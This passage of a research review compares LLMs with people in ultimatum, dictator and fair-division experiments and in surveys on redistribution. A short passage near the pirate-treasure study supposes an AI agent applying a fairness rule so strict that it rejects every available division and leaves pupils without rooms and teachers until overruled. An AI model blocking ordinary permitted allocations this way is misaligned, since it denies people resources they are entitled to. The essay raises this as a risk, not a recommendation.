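Altruism would also explain GPT-4o's behaviour as a responder. Refusing an offer of 1 dollar out of 100 costs the other player 99 dollars, which an altruist would dislike. Altruism can therefore produce both the large gift and the low threshold for accepting offers, and a researcher who fits the Fehr-Schmidt formula will record it as a high β and a low α.

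*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about models from 2025 and earlier. Most of them favoured equal splits in dictator-style games, and the fitted Fehr-Schmidt parameters suggested more inequality aversion than people typically show. But the preference was easy to shift. Models kept more for themselves when the social context of the choice was hidden, and also under control vectors, which adjust the numbers inside a model as it computes its answer. A genuine preference for equal shares between two people should persist when the prompt describes those people differently. However, people playing dictator games also respond to framing, so these shifts are stronger evidence against treating the parameters as fixed than against treating them as humanlike.

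### Newer models disagree more

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in the ultimatum game, with pools from $10 to $10,000. They varied whether each player was a person or an AI, and whether the model played for itself or advised someone. They asked responders for the lowest share they would accept and didn't fit parameters. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying the acceptance formula to their averages.

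| Model | Average offer (%) | Lowest acceptable share (%) | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1 | 16.5 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |

Four of the six models score lower on envy than the average person, and two score far higher. GPT-5 mini, from 2025, plays almost purely for its own money, but the backwards formula would give it a β of 0.925, the highest of any model. Llama 3.2, which gives away two-thirds of the pool, would get 0.32.

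Offers vary widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. In a 10-dollar game against an AI, Araujo and Uhlig's regression estimates that Llama 3.3 offers about 92 percent when it plays for itself and 20 percent when it advises a person. In the models' written explanations, they found that fairness came up most often as a way to get the offer accepted. Mistral gave this reason for advising a person to keep 1 dollar and offer 9. Such explanations don't reliably show what caused a choice, as Araujo and Uhlig point out, but they are another reason not to treat an ultimatum offer as a measure of guilt.

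Having a model play both games is a better way to isolate the effect of possible rejection, because offers in the dictator game can't be rejected. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models on both, asking each one 150 times per condition. Five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, as people usually do: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game, so its offers in the ultimatum game were strategic.

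The other five models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) gave more when the other player couldn't refuse. The Fehr-Schmidt formula can't account for this. A proposer with a β below 0.5 gives nothing as a dictator, so she can't offer less when the other player may refuse. One with a β above 0.5 gives half in both games. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent between the splits, so she could offer almost anything. Fitting the formula to these models will still produce an α and a β, but those values won't describe how the models behave.

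Polachek and colleagues took their human benchmark from an experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in northeast India, with stakes of up to 20,000 rupees. Andersen and colleagues had worded their instructions to draw out low offers, so this benchmark is lower than most. Four models consistently offered more than the villagers, two consistently offered less, and for the other four the comparison depended on the stake. Adding an instruction to act like humans raised most models' offers, although many were already above the human level.

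*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) found that only one of twelve models matched the average human ultimatum offer of 40 percent. It also gives a reason not to assume that a low α in one game will hold in another. The envy parameter, α, is supposed to predict paying to make someone else poorer. In a game where players could pay to punish others who contributed little to a common pool, agents did so in a median of 97 percent of runs, though two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never did.

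Nobody appears to have repeated Ross and colleagues' estimates, with or without the faulty formula, on models released in 2026. The newest models that Polachek and colleagues tested came out in autumn 2025. An October preprint, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), addresses the related problem of separating a model's preferences from its mistakes. Until someone repeats the estimates on newer models, "more guilt and less envy than people" describes GPT-4o and perhaps a few of its contemporaries, and there is no good reason to expect it of a current model.

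### What an allocator would do with these numbers

Suppose a developer takes Gemma's parameters at face value and builds an allocator that adds up the Fehr-Schmidt utilities of the people it serves. For two people with payoffs x and y, where x is larger, guilt takes β(x − y) from the first person's utility and envy takes α(x − y) from the second's. The total is

$$W = x + y - (\alpha + \beta)(x - y)$$

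Only the sum of the two parameters matters here, so reversing their order changes nothing. An extra unit for the worse-off person adds 1 + α + β to the total, and an extra unit for the better-off person adds 1 − α − β. With the mean human values from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, the sum is 0.798, and the worse-off person's unit counts about 9 times as much as the better-off person's. With Gemma's values, the sum is 0.996, and the worse-off person's unit counts about 500 times as much. If the payoffs are test scores, an allocator with Gemma's values would give up 400 points for the strong pupil to gain one point for the struggling pupil.

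If Gemma had offered 40 percent, slightly less than it did, the backwards formula would have given a β of 0.60 and a sum above 1. The allocator would then have counted every point the strong pupil gained as a loss.

The order does matter if the developer uses only one of the parameters. She might keep only α, reasoning that the objections of people who have less should decide the matter. With the human mean of 0.467, a unit given to the worse-off person would count 2.75 times as much as one given to the better-off person. With GPT-4o's 0.01, it would count 1.02 times as much, so the allocator would treat the struggling pupil almost exactly as it would if it maximised the total.

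The difference between GPT-4o's answers and people's also matters when an AI system bargains for one side. Suppose two schools share a tutoring budget and each has an AI agent to bargain for it. An agent tuned on GPT-4o's answers would give away half the budget if it chose the split, and would accept 1 percent if the other school chose. An agent tuned on the human averages would keep everything when it chose, and would refuse any offer below 24 percent. The GPT-4o agent would lose nothing itself by being generous, but its school's pupils would get fewer hours of tutoring, and the other school would soon learn to offer it 1 percent.

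## Do models divide goods as people do?

In a bargaining game over money, an equal split is easy to find because a dollar is worth the same to both players. Many real divisions are harder, as when two heirs value the same piano very differently and neither can take half of it. Economists and computer scientists call these fair-division problems, in which each person places a value on each item and somebody has to decide who gets what.

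### Four standards, four answers

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives a small example with two people and three goods. The goods can't be split, but the person deciding may throw one away.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Person 1 | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Value to Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Four common standards of a good division each select a different one.

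| Standard | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Values received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equitable | C | A | 35 and 35 |
| Envy-free | A | B | 45 and 40 |
| Maximin | A | B and C | 45 and 65 |
| Largest total | A and C | B | 80 and 40 |

An equitable allocation minimizes the gap between the best-off and worst-off person, and here it reduces that gap to zero. In an envy-free allocation, nobody prefers the other's share. Here, Person 1 has a good they value at 45 and values Person 2's at 20, while Person 2 has a good they value at 40 and values Person 1's at 35. Good C is left unused because no envy-free division uses all three goods. Each person's values add up to 100, so if all three were allocated, each person would need a share they value at 50 or more, and no division gives both of them that much.

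Maximin raises the worst-off person's value to 45, but Person 1 envies Person 2 under this division because Person 1 values Person 2's goods, B and C, at 55 together. Giving each good to whoever values it most produces the largest total value.

Strict equality can leave everyone worse off. The equitable allocation gives each person 35, while the envy-free one gives them 45 and 40. People's willingness to accept that loss is the main difference between them and the models.

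### Ten problems and four models

In 2007, the economists Herreiner and Puppe asked people to solve ten problems of this kind. Hosseini and Khanna gave the same ten to four 2024 models that companies have since replaced: GPT-4o (the May version), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. They asked each model for the allocation it considered fairest and told it there were no correct answers. Each model answered each problem 100 times. The table gives the percentage of all answers that met each standard, and one answer can meet several.

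| | Equitable | Envy-free | Maximin | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 |

GPT-4o was close to people on two of the four standards, and Claude avoided envy more often than people did. But all four models chose equitable allocations about a quarter as often as people did. They also chose the allocation with the largest total more often than people did, and Llama chose it about three times as often.

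The contrast is sharpest in the sixth problem, which has three people and four goods. These were people's most common answers.

| Values received | Standards met | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | equitable | 32.6 |
| 48, 60, 52 | envy-free and maximin | 28.1 |
| 48, 40, 52 | envy-free, with one good thrown away | 18.4 |
| 48, 20, 97 | largest total | 7.9 |

GPT-4o chose "45 each" in one of 100 answers, and the other three models never chose it. GPT-4o and Claude most often chose the second row (43 and 57 times), Gemini the third (29 times) and Llama the fourth (69 times).

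The second row gives all three people more than the first, so a third of the participants preferred a division that leaves everyone with less. No value of the Atkinson inequality-aversion parameter (ε) can produce that choice, because the formula always scores an allocation higher if everybody has more, even in the limit where it becomes maximin. A developer who wanted an allocator to respect these participants would need a different formula that penalises the gap itself. She might also decide that GPT-4o's usual answer was better, but that would be a reason to overrule people and wouldn't be evidence that the model can stand in for them.

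People's preference for equality also varied a lot between problems. In one problem with six goods, only 9.3 percent chose an allocation worth 45 to each person, while half chose one worth 52, 48 and 51. They may not have minded such a small gap, or they may not have found the equal allocation, since there are 4,096 ways to hand out or discard six goods among three people.

People and models made similar choices about wasting goods. In the first problem, two people each value a third good at only 5, and giving it to either of them would upset a nearly equal split of 49 and 48. Seventy percent of human respondents threw the third good away, and the models also tended to discard it.

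### Five units of money

Three of the ten problems include money, which the divider can split in any way. In the simplest, the obvious allocation gives three people goods worth 45, 40 and 45 to them and leaves five units of money to hand out. Giving all five to the second person brings everyone to 45. Nobody has to lose anything for equality here, because no other division would make one person better off without making another worse off.

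Fifty-five percent of people found this solution. GPT-4o gave it in 8 answers out of 100 and Gemini in 2, and Claude and Llama never gave it. Another 13 percent of people gave the money to the third person, who would otherwise have envied the first. Gemini was the only model to do that, in 4 answers.

To see how the models used money, Hosseini and Khanna wrote simpler problems. In one, two people both value one good at 60 and the other at 40, and there are 50 units of money. Giving 15 units to the person with the better good and 35 to the other leaves both with 75. Every model except GPT-4o tended to split the money equally, which leaves one person with 85 and the other with 65, the same gap of 20 as before the money was divided. This looks like the habit that Dodivers and Rafai suspected was behind ChatGPT's equal splits in the dictator game.

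### Writing an answer and picking one

For five problems, Hosseini and Khanna then listed four or five possible allocations, mostly people's favourites, and asked each model to pick the fairest instead of writing its own. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal allocation more than 60 percent of the time in every problem, and Claude chose it more than 70 percent of the time in all but the problem with money. In the sixth problem, both models picked the equal allocation more than 80 percent of the time, although GPT-4o had written it down only once in 100 tries and Claude never had.

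The most likely explanation is that the two models could not find the equal allocation. Four goods can be divided among three people in 256 ways, counting those that discard something, and only one of these gives everybody the same amount above zero. In that division, nobody receives the good they value most. The models' written explanations describe handing out goods one at a time to people who value them highly, and that procedure will never produce the equal division.

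In a further test, the researchers told each model outright to find the allocation that everyone values equally. On the example with two people and three goods, which has only 27 divisions, GPT-4o succeeded 16 times in 100, Claude 12 times, and Gemini and Llama once each. All four succeeded at least 88 times when told to maximise the total instead. If a model can't find the equal division when that is the whole task, its failure to propose one is weak evidence of what it would favour.

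This explanation doesn't apply to Gemini and Llama, which picked the equal option from the menu less than 2 percent of the time. On another menu, where every option was unequal, Gemini chose the largest gap in 93 of 100 answers and Llama in 73, while GPT-4o chose the smallest gap in 89 and Claude in 73. Both formats therefore suggest that Gemini and Llama tolerate inequality.

When GPT-4o and Claude chose from a menu, which removed the need to search for an allocation, both picked the equal option in the six-good problem more than 80 percent of the time. Only 9 percent of people had proposed that option, or about 12 percent of those who proposed one of the four allocations on the menu. These models therefore appear far more averse to inequality than people when choosing from a menu and far less averse when they have to find an allocation themselves, so the menu results may not show their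 true preferences. There is no human figure for the menu itself, because Herreiner and Puppe's participants wrote their own answers.

Adding information to the menu also changed the models' answers. In the sixth problem, every model except GPT-4o changed its favourite option when the menu stated how many people had chosen each one. When the menu explained which standards each option met, three models moved towards options labelled maximin and Llama moved towards options labelled equitable. Hosseini and Khanna suspect that the models were reacting to those words.

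Even formatting changed the models' answers. The researchers normally let a model answer freely and then asked it to restate its choice in a fixed format. When they asked for the fixed format straight away, the most common answer changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. Asked this way, Gemini gave the same answer to the six-good problem 99 times in 100, but gave that answer only 7 times after the researchers reordered the goods.

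A developer who wants to know how much inequality a model will accept should therefore ask in the format the deployed system will use. If the school district's system will write its own timetable, its choices from a menu of timetables are a poor guide to what it will write. Asking in several formats is better still, because an answer that stays the same across formats is more likely to reflect something stable in the model.

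### What the word "fair" does

Ten hand-made problems can't show how a model behaves in general. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tens of thousands of randomly generated problems and 4,835 real ones from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things. They had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

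For many goods, the standard was a looser one called envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1. It allows Ann to envy Bob as long as the envy would disappear if Bob gave up one item. An EF1 allocation always exists, but a fully envy-free one may not. The score is the value Ann places on her own bundle as a percentage of the value she places on Bob's after one item is removed. If she values her bundle at 35 and the rest of Bob's at 100, the score is 35 percent. The lowest score for any pair of people is the score for the whole allocation.

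| | EF1 score (%) | Total value (% of the maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 | 94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17 | 94 |
| Standard algorithm | 100 | 86 |

The algorithm in the last row picks the allocation that maximises the product of everyone's values. Its total value is six to eight percentage points lower than the models', but it fully meets the EF1 standard. The models, asked only to be "fair", came close to maximising total value.

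The design of the random problems may partly explain this. In most of them, some people's values add up to more than other people's, in the extreme case to more than twice as much. Maximising total value then means giving most of the goods to whoever has the biggest numbers. On Spliddit, each person distributes exactly 1,000 points, so nobody can gain by reporting higher values for everything. The models' EF1 scores were higher there than on comparable random problems.

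Cookson and colleagues also varied the prompt. Describing the goods as heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams made little difference. Listing the values by good instead of by person made all three models' allocations slightly more efficient. It also made Claude's and Gemini's slightly fairer and GPT-4o's slightly less fair. These effects look much smaller than those Hosseini and Khanna found when they reordered goods, but the two findings are compatible. Cookson and colleagues averaged over many problems, so a reordering that raised the score in some and lowered it in others would barely change the average.

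The wording of the goal mattered more. Telling the models to aim for EF1, and calling it a fairness standard, raised their EF1 scores only a little. The researchers then presented the same requirement as a mathematical puzzle that mentioned neither fairness nor goods. With this wording, GPT-4o and Gemini kept up their EF1 scores even in problems where EF1 conflicted with a high total, but Claude still favoured the total.

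This result complicates the search explanation. GPT-4o and Gemini could evidently find EF1 allocations, yet they didn't when the prompt mentioned fairness. Cookson and colleagues conclude that the word makes a model mix the stated goal with its prior idea of fairness. Both explanations can be right, because EF1 allocations are much easier to find than perfectly equal ones: letting people take turns picking their favourite remaining item always produces one. A model may fail to find perfect equality because the search is too hard, and miss EF1 because the mention of fairness changes what it looks for. A developer who already has a distributive parameter would do better to give the model the formula and leave out the word "fair".

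### Judging one's own share

In these experiments the model is mostly a planner, dividing goods among other people. People also have to decide whether to accept what somebody else has given them. Hosseini and Khanna touched on this by making the model one of the three people in a problem. Human answers hardly changed when people were put in the same position, but the models' answers did, and they did not always become more selfish. As the second person in the sixth problem, Llama usually gave itself 20 while somebody else got 97. As the third person, it usually gave itself the 97. It was proposing essentially the same division both times, the one with the largest total, although this looks selfless in the first role and greedy in the second.

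Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models divide goods as people do in *Fair Like Us?*, using answers that an earlier team had collected from 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada, in spring 2024. Each participant imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. In one question, the treasure is worth 236 dollars to the participant, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth 73 dollars and must say whether that share is acceptable.

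Each person answered ten questions under one of five treatments.

| Treatment | Sees the other pirates' bundles | Knows how others value bundles | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | yes | no | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | yes | no | Keep your share or swap? |
| 4 | yes | yes | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | yes | yes | Keep your share or swap? |

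Han and colleagues counted the answers "acceptable" and "keep" as judgments that the share was fair. They matched each person with a simulated participant that received the same ten questions in the same order, with its own earlier answers still in the prompt. The main comparison covers seven models, six released in late 2024 or 2025 and one, GPT-5.6-Terra, in 2026.

The models' answers matched those of the individual people they stood in for between 55 and 67 percent of the time. Phi-4, the smallest of the seven, did best, and DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, did worst. GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61 percent of the time. Going by the published human rates, a program that called every share fair would have matched people about 55 percent of the time, about as often as DeepSeek-R1 did.

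Interpreting these scores requires an estimate of the highest achievable score as well as a baseline. On a subset of the questions, always giving the most common human answer matched 81 percent of people. But there were only about four human answers per question, and including each person's own answer when finding the most common one raises the match rate. If people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, the most common of four answers would still match 69 percent of them on average. The highest achievable score is therefore probably below 81 percent, which makes the models' scores a little less bad than they look.

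### A stricter idea of enough

The models disagreed with people mostly about shares that were nearly good enough. The table shows how often each called a share fair. "A quarter or more" means that every pirate's bundle is worth at least a quarter of the treasure to them. In the next two columns, the participant has less than a quarter. In "cut and take the worst", her share is at least as good as the worst pile she would get if she divided the treasure into four piles as evenly as she could. In "one item short", one more item would bring her up to a quarter. In the last column, she envies somebody, but wouldn't if that pirate lost one item.

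| Percent judged fair | No envy | A quarter or more | Cut and take the worst | One item short | Envy over one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81 | 66 | 46 | 48 | 39 |
| Phi-4 14B | 97 | 64 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 41 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-70B (distilled) | 82 | 58 | 42 | 42 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 53 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
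| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100 | 47 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

People and models rank the five kinds of share in much the same order. But people split roughly evenly over the near misses, while GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro reject almost all of them. In the first treatment, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all 60 shares in the "quarter or more" group and only 1 of the 120 near misses. It seems to have divided the total by four and compared each share with the result.

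DeepSeek-70B came closest to the human rates in most columns, but it matched fewer individual answers than Phi-4 did. It accepted about as many shares as its human counterparts did, though often different ones.

The lack of disagreement among simulated participants comes partly from the study's design. The researchers gave them no persona prompts and set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. At that setting, two simulated participants who saw the same question could answer it differently only if they had answered different questions earlier. The design explains the strictness less well, because the strictness also appears in models that don't allow a temperature of zero. It persisted in most models when the researchers changed the pirates to siblings or competitors.

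Han and colleagues point out that making a rule stricter doesn't make it safer. Suppose the two schools from the bargaining example use AI agents to divide rooms and teachers, and no division is completely free of envy. People might accept a division that comes close. An agent built on GPT-5.6-Terra might reject every available division, leaving the pupils without the rooms and teachers until somebody overruled it.

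### Swaps

In the fifth treatment, participants knew who would gain from a trade. The table gives the share of opportunities in which they took each kind of swap.

| Percent taken when available | People | GPT-5.6-Terra | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the participant gains | 72 | 99 | 35 |
| Neither loses | 48 | 85 | 85 |
| Only the other pirate gains | 17 | 0 | 0 |

People sometimes took a swap that hurt them and helped somebody else. Of the seven models, only Gemma ever did, about 2 percent of the time. Han and colleagues interpret the human swaps as a sign of concern for others. Some of these swaps may be mistakes, because the same people passed up about half of the swaps in which neither side would lose, and reading eight or more values correctly takes some care. A short comprehension test would help to distinguish generous swaps from mistaken ones.

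Selfishness doesn't describe all the models either, because DeepSeek-R1 took fewer selfish swaps than people did.

The swap question also changes what the answers measure. People called 73 percent of shares acceptable but kept only 31 percent when they could trade. Someone can think her share is fair and still want a better one, so a swap isn't clear evidence that she felt badly treated. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, rating 25 percent of shares acceptable but keeping 46 percent.

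Han and colleagues had another language model label what the written reasoning of Phi-4 and the two DeepSeek models was about. When these three models were shown only their own bundle, their reasoning was mostly about whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they could swap, it was mostly about their own gain, unless the allocation was envy-free. Written reasoning is only weak evidence here too, but these results fit the menu experiment, where the standard a model applied also depended on the question it had to answer.

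Persona prompts had uneven effects. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a generous person lowered its acceptance of bundles worth at least half the treasure from 100 percent to 37 percent, which fits the persona. It also lowered its acceptance of envy-free shares from 99 percent to 69 percent, which is harder to explain. A researcher who added generous personas to bring the averages closer to people's could therefore push some of them further away.

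### Training on the human answers

One way to try to correct a model that is too strict is to train it on people's answers. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4 and Gemma 3 on 1,190 of the human answers and tested them on 310 answers to questions that were not in the training data.

| Percent matching people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, all questions | 46 | 73 |
| Phi-4, "acceptable?" with values private (treatment 2) | 27 | 79 |
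| Phi-4, "acceptable?" with values public (treatment 4) | 6 | 64 |
| Gemma 3, all questions | 56 | 50 |
| Gemma 3, swap with values private (treatment 3) | 70 | 16 |

Phi-4's overall gain overstates its improvement. On the questions in the second and fourth treatments, the fine-tuned model answered "yes" every time, whereas before it had mostly answered "no". Most people say "yes" to these questions, so its score rose to the percentage of people who accept, even though it was no better at telling a good share from a bad one. Gemma got worse at the swap questions.

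Han and colleagues conclude that the training produced imitation instead of alignment, and that the human dataset is too small. The evidence for imitation is good, but I'm less sure that the dataset's size is the cause. In those two treatments, a majority of people accepted every kind of share in the table, including the near misses. A model could learn perfectly that 60 percent of people would accept a certain share and still output "yes" every time, if it always gives its most likely answer, as most of the models in the main experiment did. The researchers would have to look at the probabilities behind the answers to tell whether Phi-4 had learned how far people disagree or only to output "yes".

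Either way, the fine-tuned model's answers would hide the minority, as GPT-5.4's largely did in the life-story experiment.

### Planners, recipients and missing facts

The 2024 models often accepted large gaps when they planned for others, while most of the newer ones turned down slightly small shares when they were recipients. If current models have both tendencies, a model assigning tutoring hours for a school district could propose a timetable that maximised total points, and the agents negotiating for parents would reject it on behalf of every pupil who got less than a proportional share. However, the two sets of experiments used different models and different problems, so they don't show that any single model has both tendencies. Testing current models in both roles on the same problems would show whether one does. The result would matter more for a system that keeps allocating for years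 than for one used only once.

The problems also leave out most of what people argue about when they divide things. Each pirate's value for a silver brick is a number, and no pirate is poor, dug up the chest alone or lost out last time. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their standards take no account of need, merit or earlier disadvantage. Even their version with refugees and relief supplies omits who has children or who has lost a house. Cookson and colleagues have siblings divide their parent's heirlooms without mentioning who looked after the parent.

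Facts like these change human answers a great deal. Harrs and Sterba found this with spectators, and Gilgen and Zangger found it with hospital salaries. A model could reproduce every answer in Herreiner and Puppe's ten problems and still treat a prize won by a coin flip the same as one earned by work.

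## Do simulated answers match surveys on redistribution?

Surveys about redistribution involve facts that the treasure problems leave out. People asked whether incomes in their country should be more equal will have their own ideas about who earned their money, who was lucky and who needs help. Each participant's answers are also available for large surveys, so researchers can compare the average, spread and subgroup differences in a model's answers with those of thousands of people.

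### Two questions from the World Values Survey

*ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on two questions from the 2017 American wave of the World Values Survey, which has asked people in over 120 societies about their beliefs since 1981. Both questions use a scale from 1 to 10. On the first, 1 means incomes should be more equal and 10 means there should be greater incentives for individual effort. On the second, 1 means the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone and 10 means people should take more responsibility for themselves. The model answered as 2,463 virtual respondents with the same mix of age, race, education, household income and other characteristics as the survey's participants.

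| Question | People's average | GPT-3.5's average | People's standard deviation | GPT-3.5's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes (1) or incentives for effort (10) | 4.94 | 5.83 | 2.84 | 1.25 |
| Government (1) or people themselves (10) responsible | 5.56 | 5.42 | 2.97 | 1.37 |

The model leaned further than people towards rewarding effort on the first question, and very slightly further towards government on the second. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 had no consistent leaning on income inequality, although earlier studies had placed ChatGPT to the left of the American public.

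The model's second average almost exactly matches people's, but its standard deviation is less than half of theirs. People's answers clustered in the middle and at both ends of the scale, whereas the model's formed a bell curve. The researchers had tried several prompts and settings and kept the ones that came closest to the human data, so the table probably overstates how well the model matches people. In an earlier run, also in 2024, the model's average on the first question was 6.4. In that run, 20 percent of the Americans surveyed chose 1, the most egalitarian answer. The model never chose 1, and it chose 7 for 44 percent of its simulated respondents.

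That run did no better at reproducing subgroup differences. With other characteristics held constant, moving from the bottom to the top of a ten-step income scale raised people's answers by 1.7 points on the first question and 2.4 on the second, but raised the simulated answers by only 0.4 and 0.8. Richer simulated respondents were less keen on redistribution, as richer Americans are, but the gap was much too small.

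On the second question, the model reversed the effect of age. Being fifty years older moved real respondents about a point towards personal responsibility, but moved simulated respondents about a point towards government. The model also got the effect of education wrong on the first question, where real graduates leaned towards equality and simulated graduates leaned towards effort. The simulated average on the second question nearly matched the survey average, so it doesn't reveal these errors.

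Zhou and colleagues also tried GPT-4, which did about as well or worse and often failed to give a usable answer. Both models are now several generations old.

### Fourteen thousand people and their stand-ins

Suchecki and Florès (2026) ran a much larger test with newer models in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They drew 14,000 participants from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and wrote a persona prompt for each. The prompt gave the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances (such as age, education and how well they live on their income) and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. In October 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, answered 15 attitude questions for each persona, and the researchers compared these answers with the person's own.

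One question asked how strongly the respondent agreed that the government should reduce differences in income levels.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards redistribution, in human standard deviations | – | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Answers on the most frequent option | 43% | 51% | 51% |
| Variance, as a multiple of people's | 1 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Share of its own variance that the persona predicts | 9% | 62% | 71% |

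Replacing people with either model shifts average support for redistribution by nearly half a standard deviation, which is large. In Harrs and Sterba's American study, the highest and lowest income brackets differed in their support by about as much (0.46 standard deviations), though the two studies measured support differently.

GPT-3.5 had leaned towards rewarding effort on the first World Values Survey question, so the direction of the error isn't constant. The questions differ as well as the models, since the European question doesn't mention any drawback to reducing income differences, while the American one sets equality against incentives. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) put European Social Survey questions to ChatGPT itself and found that its answers also varied by question. They were at the extreme left on eight of fourteen questions, but less extreme on inequality and the size of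 government. On whether a fair society needs small differences in living standards, ChatGPT's answer was to the right of where it placed itself politically.

Suchecki and Florès found that both models' averages moved in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions. Compared with people, simulated respondents were more interested in politics, more worried about the climate and less keen on obedience in children. Such answers might make a good impression on an interviewer, and post-training could have taught the models to give them, but the experiment can't show whether it did. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions, as Neuman proposed, would help answer this. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study by Grief-Albert and colleagues that made this comparison using Pew Research Center's American panel. The base models' answers were closer to the human distribution and kept more of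 the differences between demographic groups.

### When the persona decides too much

Survey respondents who match a persona on all 31 attributes would still disagree about redistribution. When Suchecki and Florès used a regression to predict people's answers from those attributes, it accounted for only 9 percent of the variance. The other 91 percent came from things the persona leaves out, such as a spell of unemployment, a rich relative or the respondent's mood that day.

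The same regression explained 62 percent of the variance in Gemini's answers and 71 percent in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the persona determines the simulated answers far more strongly than it determines the answers of the people it describes.

A high percentage could simply reflect the fact that the models' answers vary less in total. To rule this out, the researchers expressed the variation that the persona produces as a fraction of the variance in people's answers:

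$$\text{persona-driven variation} = R^2 \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{model})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{people})}$$

R² is the share of a source's own variance that the regression predicts. Multiplying it by the source's total variance gives 0.367 for Gemini (0.618 × 0.594), 0.343 for GPT-5-mini (0.712 × 0.482) and 0.092 for people. Differences between profiles therefore account for about four times as much variation in the models' answers on redistribution as in people's, even though the models' answers vary less overall. The models exaggerate how much people with different profiles disagree and leave out most of the disagreement among people with the same profile.

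The models' answers also depend on different attributes than people's answers do. Country was the best predictor of people's views on redistribution, accounting for 36 percent of the predictable variation. For both models, the best predictor was how much the person valued equal treatment and equal opportunities. This value accounted for 48 percent of the predictable variation for Gemini and 67 percent for GPT-5-mini, but only 14 percent for people. Relative to the variance in people's answers, it affected Gemini's answers about 13 times as much as people's, and GPT-5-mini's about 18 times as much.

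Many people who value equal opportunities think unequal results are fine once everyone has had a chance. Harrs and Sterba's meritocrats who attributed inequality to merit may be among them. A model that treats equal opportunity and equal income as nearly the same thing will misjudge these people. The models' inference is still understandable, since someone who cares about equal opportunities might well want smaller income gaps.

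The prompt may have encouraged this, because it listed the 21 values immediately before the question, always in the same order, and told the model to role-play a consumer. Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential attributes for each question and had GPT-5-mini answer again for 1,000 personas. Across the 15 questions, about half of the persona-driven variation disappeared, and the answers became more uniform, with the share on the most frequent option rising from 45 to 55 percent.

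Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't restore the missing disagreement either. GPT-5-mini answered the redistribution question three times for each of the 1,000 personas, and gave the same answer all three times for 85 percent of them. The variation between repeated answers was about 8 percent as large as the variation among people that the personas don't explain.

Some of the human variation is surely noise, because people misread questions and change their minds. But Suchecki and Florès calculate that noise would have to make up nearly 90 percent of the variance in people's answers about redistribution to explain the gap with GPT-5-mini, which is hard to believe even for a question about government policy.

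As in the life-story experiment, a model can guess the usual answer well and still understate how much people disagree. After the researchers subtracted each model's average shift, the model's answer on redistribution was, about two-thirds of the time, closer to the typical answer for that profile than the real person's answer was.

Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples. The paper argues against using such samples in place of individual respondents, so this commercial interest seems unlikely to explain its main findings.

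### A regression does better

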